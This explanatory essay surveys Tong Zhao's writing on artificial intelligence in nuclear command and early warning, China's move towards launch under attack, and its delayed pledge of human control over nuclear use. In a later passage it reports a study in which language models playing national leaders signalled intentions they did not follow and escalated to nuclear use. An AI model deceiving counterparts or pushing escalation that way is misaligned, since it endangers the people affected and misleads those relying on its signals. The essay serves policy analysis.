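# Tong Zhao on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning

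## Tong Zhao and the systems that warn of a nuclear attack

Tong Zhao is a scholar of nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He studied physics and then international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and earned a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His Carnegie Europe profile, *Tong Zhao*, also lists a job in the foreign affairs office of Beijing's city government and a nuclear security fellowship at Harvard. He worked for Carnegie in Beijing for years and now works in Washington. Most of his writing is about China's nuclear weapons, including the politics behind the country's changing nuclear policy, its missile submarines and its dispute with the United States over missile defence. He writes about artificial intelligence where software might help to detect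 an attack, advise a leader or carry a launch order.

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. Early warning, which is part of NC3, uses satellites, radars and analysts to detect and assess a possible missile attack. Governments keep much of this secret, and most of what is public concerns the United States. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate of more than 200 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and call most of the infrastructure a Cold War relic. They write that China has a much simpler network and can add new technology quickly because it has no old hardware to refit.

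### Detection and confirmation

A long-range missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes how US infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once and send the data to ground stations. The stations pass it to the Pentagon's command centre, the US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Duty teams then tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. If they are confident enough, and especially if the country is already in a crisis, the president could hear of it within minutes of the launch.

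Software already does much of this work. Saltini and colleagues explain that the system automatically generates an alert when sensor data cross a preset threshold, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, reports that the United States combines warning data from several command centres using "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people. Human operators still interpret the result.

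Systems that warn of a missile attack will always produce some false reports. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Peter Hayes (2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document that the government released with redactions. It divides warning into detection (telling a missile launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens American interests) and notification. Operators can adjust the trade-off between catching every launch and raising false alarms, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Commanders accept more false reports of short-range missiles in a war zone to get warnings faster, but they want almost no false reports of an attack on North America. The procedures may have changed since 2011, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

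Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules, could improve both detection and discrimination. Agahi (2026) gives examples in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor has begun to fail. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

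Five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, provide a second check on an infrared warning. They have a range of 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch, Knight-Boyle writes, depending on the launch site. It is worth waiting for them because radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so whatever causes an error in one is unlikely to cause an error in the other.

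Accounts differ on how strictly the Americans follow this. Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. But Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, suggests that satellite data alone might be enough to wake the president. (Hays, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, is a different person from Hayes.) Knight-Boyle notes that a president short of time could also order a launch before the radars had provided any data.

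### Options and orders

While the sensors work, officials gather on a secure line. Hays describes a series of conferences. The first assess the warning data, the next coordinate a response as the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and the last oversee the sending of orders. More senior people join at each stage, though in a massive surprise attack the duty officer would probably bring in the president immediately. But Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, notice often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

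That commander briefs the president on the choices, which are listed in a "black book" inside the briefcase that a military aide carries wherever the president goes. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense, planners cut it down to something a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president may also ask for a new plan. Knight-Boyle found that Strategic Command can plan a small strike fairly quickly, but that a crisis would not leave time to plan one with hundreds of weapons, partly because lawyers have to review it.

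Decision-support systems sort information or propose options for a human who makes the decision. According to Saltini and colleagues, command centres already have programs that quickly lay out options and their consequences. They expect AI to go further. It could merge intelligence reports with sensor data and recommend courses of action within moments. It could also keep generating and re-ranking strike plans as new targets appear, a job that now takes planning staffs much longer. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried more about these uses than about any others they discussed. They saw little danger in AI that schedules maintenance, but more in AI that plans, picks targets or advises, especially when an answer is needed quickly and nobody can check it.

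After making a choice, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and the Pentagon's war room checks it, which takes a few seconds by Blair's account. Formatting and transmitting the order, which is shorter than a tweet, takes a couple of minutes. Crews in the underground launch centres then need little more than a minute to complete their checklist, so as many as 400 land-based missiles could be in the air less than five minutes after the president gives the order. Submarines need about 15 minutes. No other official has to approve the order, and nobody can call the missiles back.

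This end of the chain is also partly automated. Once a person has decided to launch, pre-programmed systems compose the launch message. Saltini and colleagues see a growing role for AI in routing messages around links that an enemy has jammed or destroyed, which has to be done faster than human operators can manage. Two people must still act independently at critical steps before a weapon can be launched.

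### The minutes left for the decision

If the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, waiting for radar uses up roughly the first ten, and launching land-based missiles in response takes up to five at the end. The remaining 15 minutes have to cover assessing the data, finding the president, assembling whoever can be found, holding the briefing and making the decision, with some margin before the first warheads land.

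Estimates of the president's share of this time vary widely. The Congressional Research Service gives less than ten minutes. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations the briefing might shrink to 30 seconds and the time to deliberate and decide to six minutes or less. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, written during the Obama administration, quoted a figure of at most twelve minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis later gave a lower figure of two or three minutes at best, because he subtracted the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm. All of these figures are estimates that depend on how long each analyst allows for the earlier steps, and even the longest is short for a decision of this size.

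The deadline comes from a policy called launch under attack, or launch on warning, which means firing back after sensors detect an attack but before it destroys one's own forces. (Hays uses "launch under attack" only for a launch after the first warheads have gone off.) Missiles in silos cannot move, and the command network is an obvious target, so a president who waits may lose both. Blair argued that submarines at sea could wait months for orders and that the country should give up launch on warning. He also argued that the existing routine amounts to "jamming" the president, pushing for a quick order to retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of the option reply that the president is free to delay, and that no president or adviser would be likely to read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack.

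So the shortage of time is partly a choice. One of the main attractions of AI is that faster software might give the leader a few more minutes, but participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop pointed out that a change of doctrine could do the same, possibly at less risk. This also applies to China, which has been moving towards launch under attack and so towards the same time pressure.

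### Software that advises and software that launches

In every use of AI described so far, a person still gives the launch order. An AI that decided to launch would take in the warning data and send the order without human approval. Saltini and colleagues state that today's American decision-support systems do not do this. In 1985, the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, which Brown and Lewis describe as semi-automatic. It used missiles that carried electronics instead of warheads. They were meant to fly above the destruction and broadcast the launch order to any surviving Soviet missiles, so that retaliation would follow even if an attack had destroyed communications on the ground.

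The safeguard is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take the critical step until a person approves it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the wording to a 2012 Pentagon definition of weapons that need an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action, but the system can begin it without approval. Several nuclear-armed states have endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did so jointly in November 2024. However, governments have no agreed rules on how far AI may inform the decision a person makes.

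That gap matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop cited considerable research on it, including findings that people will follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. A president with six minutes and a screen that reads "attack confirmed" is in the loop, but whether the president is in a position to reject that warning depends on what other information is available.

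The standard example of someone who did disagree is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Soviet officials had 23 minutes to decide on a response, according to Connecticut Public's *In Renewed Focus On Nuclear Deterrence, Nonproliferation Expert Recalls A Close Call* (2016). Petrov correctly judged the alarm false and did not recommend retaliation. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual cloud formations, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*.

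Petrov had no better data than the machine, but he had an idea of what an American attack would be for. Five missiles could do little harm to the Soviet nuclear force and would bring certain retaliation, so a real first strike would almost certainly have been far larger. The system could detect a flash that looked like a launch, but it had no way to assess whether such a launch made sense. This is still a single case, and Brookings concedes that a different officer might have read five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Adding a second kind of sensor guards against the same error with less reliance on the character of the officer on shift, since sunlight on a cloud does not show up on radar as a missile.

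Zhao wants people to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and he has tried to explain why Beijing was cautious about promising that they would. His record on AI consists of a few scattered statements, most of them short, and material from a group he belonged to, which does not necessarily represent his own views. Carnegie Europe's list of his research subjects includes deterrence, arms control and hypersonic weapons, but not AI.

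## Does AI make a mistaken launch more or less likely?

A mistaken nuclear launch requires a leader to believe wrongly that an attack is under way and to act before anyone finds the error. AI could make this more likely by shortening the time for a decision, producing or passing on a false warning, or making people too ready to believe one. It could also reduce all three risks. Zhao has written mostly about the conditions for such a mistake, especially in China, which once could not launch quickly.

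### China's move towards launch under attack

For decades China stored its warheads separately from its missiles. According to an announcement of a seminar by Zhao on the subject at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, this policy would have delayed retaliation for hours or possibly days after an attack. A false alarm could therefore do little harm, because China would probably discover the error before any crew could fire. The delay also suited China's pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict.

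In *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015), Zhao cited a Chinese defence white paper suggesting that the country might be developing an early-warning system. In *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* (2024), he described a shift from a relaxed posture to a "rapid response" stance, with launch under attack as a possible next step. He doubted that a settled plan lay behind the shift, writing that the build-up perplexed many Chinese nuclear experts and might owe more to Xi Jinping's political instincts than to a worked-out strategy. If he is right, the experts best placed to ask how a new warning system might fail have little opportunity to do so.

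Zhao went further in *Foreign Policy* in August 2025. In the opening of his article, which appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/7/25* (2025), he calls launch under attack "one of the Cold War's most dangerous nuclear practices" and says that China may be preparing to adopt it. Logan and Saunders (2025) conclude in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, that China already has everything a rudimentary version needs, including sensors that can track an incoming strike and nuclear forces on alert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production.

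Logan and Saunders argue, according to Asia Times, that this posture does not formally break China's no-first-use pledge, since China would still fire only after detecting an attack. But the posture might require leaders to give commanders launch authority in advance. And if China launched on a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

AI is relevant because someone has to interpret the sensor data within minutes. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, thinks the move towards launch on warning gives Beijing more reason to use AI for this. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that already use AI for situational awareness and decision-making.

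### Less time to decide

Anything that forces an earlier launch decision, or makes missiles on the ground easier to destroy, leaves less time to check whether a warning is real. AI can do this without being part of the command system. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of software that helps an enemy find missile submarines. Submarines let a country wait before launching because they are hard to find. If they become easier to find, an enemy has more reason to try a disarming first strike, and the country has more reason to fire early.

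Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports on a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help find and strike the country's missiles. Even if this fear is unfounded, a government that believes its missiles are exposed will want to be able to launch them quickly.

Faster or less predictable weapons have a similar effect. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time available for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to under ten minutes. This probably applies more to countries that rely on ground radar, because an infrared satellite would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, though it could not tell where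 the glider was going.

Zhao's own argument about mistaken launch concerns launch under attack, whatever software a country uses. Slides from his 2024 talk, which the disarmament school ISODARCO (2024) published, list rapid response, early warning and launch under attack under "crisis escalation risk". According to the Princeton announcement, prompt launch would leave less time to decide and make technical or operational errors both more likely and more serious. The abstract of the print version of his *Foreign Policy* article, *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy* (2025), also mentions pressure on China's leaders and the danger that they might misread a threat. The link between AI and shorter decision time comes from Lin and AI Frontiers.

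### False and manipulated warnings

In the simplest case, a sensor or program reports an attack that is not happening, the report goes up the chain of command, and nobody can disprove it in time. Machine learning may reduce the number of these false alarms, but it has no examples of a large nuclear attack to learn from. Lin adds that people generally cannot follow how an advanced system reached its conclusion, and that they can recognise a bad output only if they have accurate information to compare it with.

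Lin's main example is a false alarm in November 1979, caused by a training tape in an operational American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would therefore "almost certainly" have taken it for an attack. Better pattern recognition would not have helped, because the data did match the pattern of an attack, and someone had to look beyond the data to recognize the false alarm.

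An enemy could also plant false data there. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest study of this danger between China and the United States. It came out of a four-year joint project of Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Zhao was one of the experts the Chinese team consulted, but he was not an author, so the study's conclusions are not necessarily his.

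The study is mostly about hacking. Its central finding is that the victim of an intrusion cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both begin in the same way. A state might enter a rival's warning network just to check that no strike is coming. If the rival discovers the intruder, who could be about to blind its sensors, it may raise its alert level or feel pressure to use its weapons while it still can. The first state then sees its rival's forces going on alert. Levite and colleagues also describe how hackers interested only in conventional forces might break into systems that serve nuclear forces too.

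Identifying the intruder is also hard. In one case the study cites, Russian hackers reportedly took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries. In another, the attackers of the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false evidence pointing to North Korea. A third party could use similar deception to set China and the United States against each other.

The study makes one limited point about AI, which is that adding it to early warning and command further complicates systems that already mix old and new parts, and may make them harder for both their operators and their enemies to understand. This is a judgement by specialists working from public information, since the details of the real networks are secret. Members of a more recent US-China dialogue warn more directly that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing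 with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### How much a better warning system helps

A made-up example shows why even an accurate system gives mostly false alarms. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Zhao. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there will be about ten false alarms and, on average, one real one. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

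(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

The table compares some ways to improve on this. In the rows with two sensors, the alarm counts only if both report an attack.

| Source of the alarm | False alarms in 10,000 days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 | 9% |
| One sensor with a tenth of the false alarms | 1 | 50% |
| Two sensors that share all their errors | 10 | 9% |
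| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 1 | 50% |
| Two fully independent sensors | 0.01 | 99% |

An AI that removed nine out of ten false alarms would be a large improvement, but a leader who trusted its warnings would still be wrong half the time. Adding a second independent sensor does much better, though it raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. Most of the second sensor's value is lost if even a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also set it off.

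That is a reason to be careful about software that merges everything into one assessment. If the same program interprets both the satellite and radar data, a flaw in it can affect both. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China probably lacks a rule requiring confirmation from two kinds of sensor. The paper also describes Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors and optimism that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and argues that both could undermine such a rule.

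The result also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. If a leader in a crisis puts the chance at 1 in 100 that day, the same alarm from the same single sensor implies a 91% chance of an attack. That figure is right only if the leader's initial estimate is justified. If the leader has exaggerated the enemy's intentions, he or she will be almost sure of an attack on evidence that is usually false, and no sensor can correct for that exaggeration. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, does not discuss warning data in this way, but he describes how such fears arise. Beijing sees American talk of limiting damage from a Chinese strike as preparation for fighting a nuclear war, while American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear use if it is losing a conventional one. He urges both governments to stop defaulting to worst-case readings of each other.

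### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias develops more slowly. A program is right for years, so its operators gradually stop checking it. When it gives a false warning, they pass it on, and their superiors take it for a human judgement. By the time the warning reaches the leader, several people may appear to have confirmed it, though nobody has checked it.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, support this argument with past accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supposed to control. Depp and Scharre also cite the Air France 447 crash and the two 737 MAX crashes. They think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly notice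 a fault and take over.

They add that the wording of a program's output matters. Suppose a program has learned to recognise a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information. If it reports "preparing to launch", it has added a conclusion that the data may not support, and the analyst may not realise this. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern, that AI across the whole command system may give leaders false confidence in what they are told.

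Accidents are good evidence that the problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because nobody records the times an operator noticed a mistake and overruled the machine. The accidents also have several causes, as Depp and Scharre acknowledge in the Patriot case. A missile crew in wartime may also behave differently from staff at a warning centre, who see many anomalies and almost never a real attack.

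In his 2024 article, Zhao came closest to naming automation bias when he suggested that China and the United States discuss realistic simulations to show decision-makers the "potential pitfalls of AI in supporting decisions".

### The case for using AI

Depp and Scharre think that AI in nuclear operations, used properly, could reduce the danger of war by improving warning and by making a country's ability to retaliate more resilient. Resilience may be the more important benefit, because a leader who is confident that enough weapons and communications will survive an attack has no need to hurry. The Soviet Perimeter system followed this logic. In theory, it gave leaders longer to decide because it guaranteed retaliation even if they were killed. Depp and Scharre reject such systems as too dangerous in an accident, but AI that keeps communications working under attack could give leaders the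 same extra time more safely.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning and intelligence could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it gives leaders more time to decide. Lin agrees that AI could help resolve conflicting signals faster, but notes that it might also produce more false indications of attack in some circumstances.

Lin sees much of AI's promise in routine work. Software could predict when parts will fail, or plan missile routes long before any war. It could also help control access to the weapons by flagging signs of trouble in the records of people who work with them, or by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk. He considers AI less risky where mistakes do little harm, where people have time to review the output, and where they can check it against known facts. By those standards, AI is better suited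 to maintenance than to early warning, where a mistake could start a nuclear war, time is short, and the final proof that a warning was correct is a nuclear explosion.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are so far "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They mention cybersecurity for the nuclear command network as one area of progress. Better cybersecurity would help against the intrusions that worried Levite and colleagues.

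### Fears of a machine that launches

AI Frontiers argues that researchers and the press are too preoccupied with AI that starts a nuclear war by itself, which no government is likely to allow. Enemies would try to fool such a system with false inputs, and engineers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to this. American legislation also calls for a human in the loop. Above all, political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions.

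One of its targets is a King's College London study that made headlines in February 2026. Language models in the study resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated international crises, according to AI Frontiers. The Irregular Warfare Center describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders and gave each model intelligence assessments, a chain of command and a range of ways to escalate. All three signalled intentions they did not follow and escalated under pressure, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent.

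In these simulations, a model made the leader's decisions, which is the arrangement that AI Frontiers considers least likely. The results do not show how well AI would distinguish a missile from a glint of sunlight. They may be more relevant to decision-support systems. If a model with the same tendencies drafted options for a real leader, those options might favour escalation, and a leader with six minutes would have little time to think of others. The simulations did not test how a human would respond to such advice.

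The AI Frontiers essay gives more weight to the risks of an AI arms race that makes each side feel less secure, of deception and overconfidence, and of weapons that leave less time to respond. The last two again involve false beliefs and short deadlines, so the essay is less reassuring than its title suggests. Lin, who also dismisses the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes as a caricature, gives another example. An AI authorized to attack satellites in a conventional war might destroy some that also serve nuclear forces, and the other side could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

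The weakest claim in the AI Frontiers essay is that leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice. A president may be as self-assured as the essay assumes, but duty officers judge the warning first. If every report the president sees has passed through the same program, self-assurance offers little protection against its errors.

### Checking or acting faster

If AI delivers what its supporters hope for, warning systems will raise fewer false alarms and reach a verdict five minutes sooner. Chatham House expects this to help because a leader could use the extra minutes to deliberate. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cautions that faster warning may instead shorten the time for interpretation, consultation and reassessment. Officials could use the five minutes to wait for radar data and call more advisers. Or planners could build them into a quicker launch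 procedure and decide that the improved system no longer needs confirmation from a second sensor.

Which of these happens depends on more than accuracy. A country with vulnerable silo missiles has reason to launch quickly, and Lin points out that a country without them would not need to launch on warning. The Jamestown Foundation expects China to deal with false alarms through technology and to avoid political or regulatory safeguards that might slow its response. If that is correct, China will use much of the time that AI saves to launch sooner.

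## Why China hesitated to promise human control

A promise that people will decide on nuclear use would not stop China from launching quickly, and there is no public sign that Chinese leaders want to hand the decision to a machine. Even so, Beijing avoided making the promise until November 2024, when Xi Jinping endorsed the principle. Zhao had offered reporters explanations for the hesitation before that, in November 2023 and September 2024, so his reasons can be checked against what happened.

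### The pledge that did not come in 2023

Shortly before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* cited unidentified sources who expected the two presidents to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Some American experts thought the nuclear part was realistic. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit" in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*. Zhao was more doubtful, telling the same outlet that the two sides "may not be there yet". The meeting produced no such pledge, and Biden announced only that experts from both countries would discuss AI risks and safety.

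Zhao attributed China's hesitation to its competition with the United States over who writes the rules. In February 2023 the State Department had launched a declaration of voluntary norms for the "responsible" military use of AI, which 45 other countries, but not China, had joined by November. Zhao wrote that Chinese diplomacy was still focused on "rivaling and counterbalancing US efforts" to set standards, above all military ones. He explained that China often declines to endorse "responsible" uses of new military technology because it regards responsibility as a political term with no objective meaning. He also thought China was reluctant to give the UN General Assembly a bigger role. China has a veto in an expert group in Geneva, which works by consensus, but the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five while China abstained.

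The history of the American declaration supports Zhao. The February version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but US officials took the promise out after consulting other governments, so that it would not become a "stumbling block". When Zhao wrote, the promise was gone and China was still staying out. Something else in the text, or the fact that Washington had written it, must have been enough to keep China away.

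His point about the word "responsible" needs a qualification. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, note that a 2021 Chinese position paper itself promotes developing military AI responsibly, without defining what that means. So Beijing seems to object less to the word than to other governments deciding its meaning. The 2021 paper and another from 2022 also call for AI to remain under human control at all times. China had therefore accepted the general principle in writing well before anyone pressed it in Seoul, but had not explicitly applied it to nuclear launch decisions.

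### The Seoul blueprint

In September 2024 officials from nearly 100 countries, including China, met in Seoul for a summit on military AI and produced a "Blueprint for Action". It was not legally binding, according to Fortune (2024). GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 countries endorsed it but China did not. The White House had already disclosed that China had refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control.

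The blueprint's nuclear clause calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The word "informing" makes this commitment broad, because it could cover analyzing warning data and preparing options as well as the launch order.

Zhao gave his reasons to the *South China Morning Post*, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, of which he is a member, reprinted them in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. China's general approach, he said, was to take part in the talks but to be "extremely cautious" about any specific promise that could bind it in future. He then offered several more particular explanations:

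- China may fear that accepting the principle would bring pressure to be open about its nuclear weapons and its NC3.
- China wanted to delay joining international rules as a protest against American controls on advanced chips, which it needs to compete in AI.
- Beijing may not have wanted to back a mostly Western-led event organised by a US ally, or a proposition that it knew Russia opposed.
- The blueprint contained many other general commitments on military AI that China was not ready to make, because they might limit its options later.

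He added that it was "hard to tell" whether concern about AI in nuclear systems was the main obstacle. He also said China's nuclear policy experts had largely supported keeping AI out of launch authorisation, but the government seemed to have reservations.

These explanations are an outsider's informed guesses, and Zhao mostly presented them that way, though he stated the one about the chip protest without a "may". The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond when reporters asked for an explanation. The list is also hard to disprove because it is so long that almost anything China did next would fit at least one item.

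### Testing the reasons against Lima

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported that this was the first time the two countries had agreed on the point, and that it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks.

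Zhao seems not to have commented publicly on the reversal, so the weighing that follows is not his.

The protest over chip export controls is the least convincing explanation. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the White House acknowledged in Lima that the two sides still differed over the controls. If China had been withholding the promise because of them, it gave up that leverage without any visible concession on chips. In Zhao's defense, he was talking about international regulations, and two sentences from a bilateral meeting are not a regulation. But if the protest was aimed at Washington, it is odd that China refused to make the promise at a summit in Seoul and then made it to the American president.

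Fear of transparency is a more plausible explanation if it applied mainly to promises broader than the one China made. The fear did not stop Xi from accepting the principle, but the wording agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. To check whether China was keeping the blueprint's promise, which covers everything that informs a decision, outsiders would have to ask how its warning centres work. They have much less to ask about a promise that a person will give the order. RSIS researchers pointed out in October 2025 that the Lima statement does not address AI elsewhere in NC3, and that neither country's newer AI policies mention the subject.

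The statement has led to little openness since. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. China also still refuses to discuss the size of its arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). If Beijing did fear in 2024 that a promise would force it to reveal more, there is little sign of that so far.

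China's agreement in Lima fits best with the non-nuclear reasons for its earlier hesitation. Xi was dealing with Biden as an equal, with no Western-led conference and no joint text that Russia might dislike. The agreement also left out most of the blueprint's other commitments, though it kept a vague sentence about prudence. This supports Zhao's caveat that the nuclear clause may not have been the main obstacle. However, the setting, the surrounding commitments and the breadth of the nuclear clause all changed at once, so nobody can tell from Lima alone which change mattered most.

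A simpler explanation is that the promise was easy to make. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither side had been worried that the other was about to hand its weapons over to AI. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start. This explains why China could agree, but not why it had earlier declined to say the same thing.

### How Chinese analysts see it

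Chinese specialists' writing makes some of Beijing's caution look more reasonable. Jiang (2025), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, supports a human control pledge in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* and urges both leaders to reaffirm it. This is consistent with Zhao's observation that Chinese experts mostly back the principle. Jiang also sees much the same benefits and risks in AI as Western specialists do.

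Jiang writes that the pledge is meant to secure the leadership's absolute control by preventing other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions. This differs from the usual Western explanation, and a Western reader may think instead of Stanislav Petrov, the officer who doubted his computer. Under Jiang's definition, the main danger is disobedience by an officer or a program, so a command system that used AI throughout could still qualify as long as the order came from the top. Jiang recognises this problem and wants the two governments to compare what they mean by "human control".

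Chinese strategists also have a reason to keep their command network secret. Jiang describes their long-standing concern about "left-of-launch" operations, in which the United States would disable missiles before launch, for instance by hacking their command systems. Information that reassured Washington about human control might also help it plan such an attack. This matters more to China because its arsenal is far smaller than that of the United States, which RSIS puts at roughly 3,700 warheads. Jiang does not use this concern to argue against transparency, but it lends some support to the fear that Zhao attributed to Beijing.

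According to Jiang, other Chinese experts see a no-first-use pledge as the better remedy. A country that will never fire first can have a simpler command system and take its time, so it has less need of AI. From that point of view, the United States is asking for a promise about AI while avoiding the larger promise of no first use, which it has never made. The argument is serious, but China's own move towards launch under attack weakens it, because that posture brings back the time pressure.

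The complaint about chips, which Zhao connects to AI rules, also has a basis in Chinese documents. Su and Yuan found that China objected in its 2022 position paper to "exclusive groups" and to obstructing other countries' technological development. The technology controls did not, however, stop Xi from affirming human control in Lima.

Su and Yuan also cite Chinese authors who discuss using AI to analyse nuclear intelligence, improve command systems and build more autonomous launchers. These are specialists' proposals and surveys, some of which draw on foreign research, and they do not show what China has deployed. But they suggest why officials might want to avoid a text as broad as the Seoul blueprint.

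### What the governments have written and said since

China published a white paper on arms control on 27 November 2025. According to Jiang, it was the first to give a chapter to the governance of outer space, cyberspace and AI, which Jiang takes as a sign that China will be more active on these subjects. The white paper calls for humans to take ultimate responsibility and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". This wording covers more weapons than the Lima statement but does not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. It may also require less than it appears to, because China has defined autonomous weapons very narrowly, according to Breaking Defense, as systems with no human oversight that nobody can shut off once they are running.

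In 2026 the subject became part of a series of meetings between Xi and Donald Trump. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Other Chinese commentators were more suspicious. In July, Asia Times reported claims in state media that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, and predictions that more American controls would follow.

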